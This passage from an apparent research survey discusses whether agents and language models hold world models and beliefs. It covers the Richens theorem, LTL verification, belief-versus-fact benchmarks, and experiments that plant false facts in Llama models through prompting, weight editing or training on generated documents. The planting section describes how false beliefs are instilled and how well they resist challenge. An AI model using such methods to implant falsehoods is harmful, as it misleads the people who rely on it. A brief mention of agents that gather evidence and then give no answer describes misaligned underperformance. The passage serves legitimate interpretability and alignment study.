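Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent its goals. They show that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this information from the agent's choices. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities t(σ, a, σ′) that action a leads from state σ to state σ′. Other researchers use the term differently, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

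The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state.
- The agent is deterministic and takes a goal as input. For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

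If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ the estimate recovered from the policy, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.35, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a move Right slips with an unknown probability p. One goal is to start with Up and then slip at most k times in 20 attempts at Right, and the other is to start with Down and then slip more than k times in 20. The agent's first move shows which goal it treats as easier. If p is 0.35, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 suggests that p is about 7/20.

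The argument requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals concerning only the next state even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and fell as they learned to achieve longer goals.

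The recovered model has to be true of the environment, because otherwise the agent could not be as capable as the theorem assumes. This does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what the agent knows. They also give a version closer to belief, in which the agent only has to act nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, but this assumes that the agent has one and acts on it.

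For the grid agent, a world model corresponds to part of its background assumptions, such as the effect of going Up. It does not include the agent's current belief about where the monster is. The theorem's assumptions also don't hold in the grid, because the agent cannot see the monster and cannot come back from death.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and do not see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below ½. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

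The extended theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to hidden states, and after the first move the agent can do no better than move at random, so it only has to judge which goal is more likely to come true. As Cifuentes points out, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without having learned the hidden transitions. The theorem may also fail if the agent loses value by taking longer.

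### Verifying networks in every possible run

Observing an agent's choices shows only what it does in the situations that the observer tries. A verifier instead tries to prove that a formula is true in every run of a system. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this for one or more neural networks with memory that act in a partially observable environment. Its formulas are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express "always" and "eventually" but has no operator for knowledge or belief.

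The verifier turns the question into a set of numerical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any run violates the formula. A run that violates "the agent eventually reaches the goal" is infinite, so the verifier looks for a finite path that ends in a loop, such as one where the agent moves back and forth between (1,1) and (1,2) forever. To prove that an event never happens, the verifier looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, that no step leaves, and in which the event does not happen.

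Hosseini and colleagues report the first verification of such systems against properties with no time limit, and a tenfold speed-up for properties with one. They tested their method on environments from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two standard collections of reinforcement learning tasks. Agents for such tasks are usually far smaller than a language model.

A proof of a temporal property can still establish knowledge. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever a deterministic agent goes Up, the cell above is free. The knowledge of preconditions theorem then implies that whenever the agent goes Up, it knows that the cell is free. If the verifier finds a run in which the agent goes Up into a monster, the agent did not know that the cell was free. This check tests both truth and influence on action. Consistency and closure don't need testing, because knowledge in the runs-and-systems sense has both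 by definition.

Checking a formula such as K¬m₂₂ directly is harder, because the verifier has to compare all runs in which the agent has the same local state. A recurrent network's local state is a list of numbers, and two different histories may leave slightly different numbers even if the difference never affects an action. The network would then count as knowing almost everything that has happened to it. A more useful test would treat two local states as the same if the network behaves the same way after either one, but that is much harder to check.

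### Whether language models separate belief from fact

Researchers can question language models in words. Some test whether models reason correctly about a user's beliefs, which is different from having beliefs of their own. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) studies whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The final version covered 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

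In one task, the user says, "I believe that p", and then asks, "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes whether or not p is true.

| | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
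| Reduction in accuracy for a third person's beliefs ("Mary believes that p") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

If the question were about knowledge, "no" would be correct for a false p, since Kp → p is an axiom. A model that answers "no" about belief treats belief as though it had to be true. But newer models rarely make this mistake about Mary, so they distinguish belief from knowledge at least sometimes.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave the same task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 1,000 statements and 18 expressions of belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

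The models often checked whether p was true instead of answering the question. An automated judge classified 43% of a sample of their written reasoning as mainly fact-checking. On false statements, these responses were right 25% of the time, and the rest were right 76% of the time. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required or forbade it. The table gives the accuracy on false statements.

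| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Most failures therefore come from answering a different question, but about a fifth or more of answers are still wrong even with the helpful instruction. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and the larger study appeared in November 2025, so neither study shows how the closed models of 2026 perform.

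### Planting a belief and testing it

It is easier to test a model's own beliefs if the researchers know what it ought to believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a recent event that never took place, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

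- Prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- Direct editing: they changed specific weights that store the fact.
- Document training: they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web texts.

One of the false facts is that cakes bake at 450 °F, not 350 °F. If the model believes this, it should use 450 °F when it writes code for a smart oven, which tests whether the belief influences its actions. It should also draw unstated consequences, for example about the maintenance costs of bakery ovens, which tests closure.

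| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in practical tasks | mostly | rarely | mostly |
| Applies it to indirect consequences | mostly | rarely | mostly |
| Keeps it when challenged | often not | rarely | mostly |

Absurd facts were the main exception for document training. The challenges included a four-turn debate with another model and a prompt telling the model that its training had been false and that it should reason from first principles. Failing these challenges suggests that the model was following the prompt and had not changed its view. More reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs in a second model, Qwen3-32B. The beliefs may be less definite than the scores suggest, because a language model scored the answers in these behavioural tests and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous ones.

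In these tests, a model's actions usually agreed with what it said. In the experiments in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, however, some models gathered enough evidence for an answer and then gave none.

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The prompt is part of a language model's local state, and an agent may have different beliefs in different local states without contradicting itself in either, so these two responses don't make the model's beliefs inconsistent. They are still evidence against the claim that the model believes the law in general, since a general belief should hold whatever the prompt.

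### Reading beliefs from activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted facts. They counted a fact as successfully planted only if the probe classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false, which tests for consistency. Except for the absurd facts, most of those planted by prompting or document training passed.

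Prompted models pass this test but often give up the claim in a debate, so a model may not stably believe a statement even if a probe classifies it as true. Another problem, which Richens and colleagues note, is that when researchers train a probe with labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or both.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including planted ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes recognised most planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

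A probe may separate a planted fact from genuine ones even if the model believes it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected this difference. A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as a change of belief would predict.

In a related intervention on how models handle a user's belief, Nguyen and Salim reduced the models' attention to the disputed claim while the models answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy at acknowledging beliefs from 73.9% to 82.4%, and accuracy at verifying the same claims fell by only about one percentage point. In the other nine models, the effect was smaller, mixed or absent.

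### Real beliefs or a convenient description

On one view, a network that passes enough of these tests has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who ties belief to what ascribing it lets an observer predict. A model behaves like a person who believes the 450 °F figure if it uses the figure in oven code, works out what it means for bakeries and defends it in a debate. Ascribing the belief also lets an observer make predictions, which could prove wrong, about tasks that nobody has tried yet. Like the runs-and-systems definition of knowledge, this view does not require the agent to store any sentences.

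On the other view, "belief" is a convenient summary of behaviour, and the network does not have to contain anything that corresponds to it. The three agents that go Up from a smelly start support this view, because an observer can attribute almost any belief to them and adjust their supposed goals to match. The physics example shows that a summary based on one set of prompts can fail on another.

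The second view is more convincing when the only evidence is a few choices by an agent whose goals are unknown. It is less convincing for the plausible facts planted by document training. When researchers changed a single fact, the model's answers, practical work and activations changed together, which a mere summary would give no reason to expect. The same evidence does not support saying that the model believes in an inverse cube law of gravity, so attributing beliefs to a network has to be justified separately for each statement.
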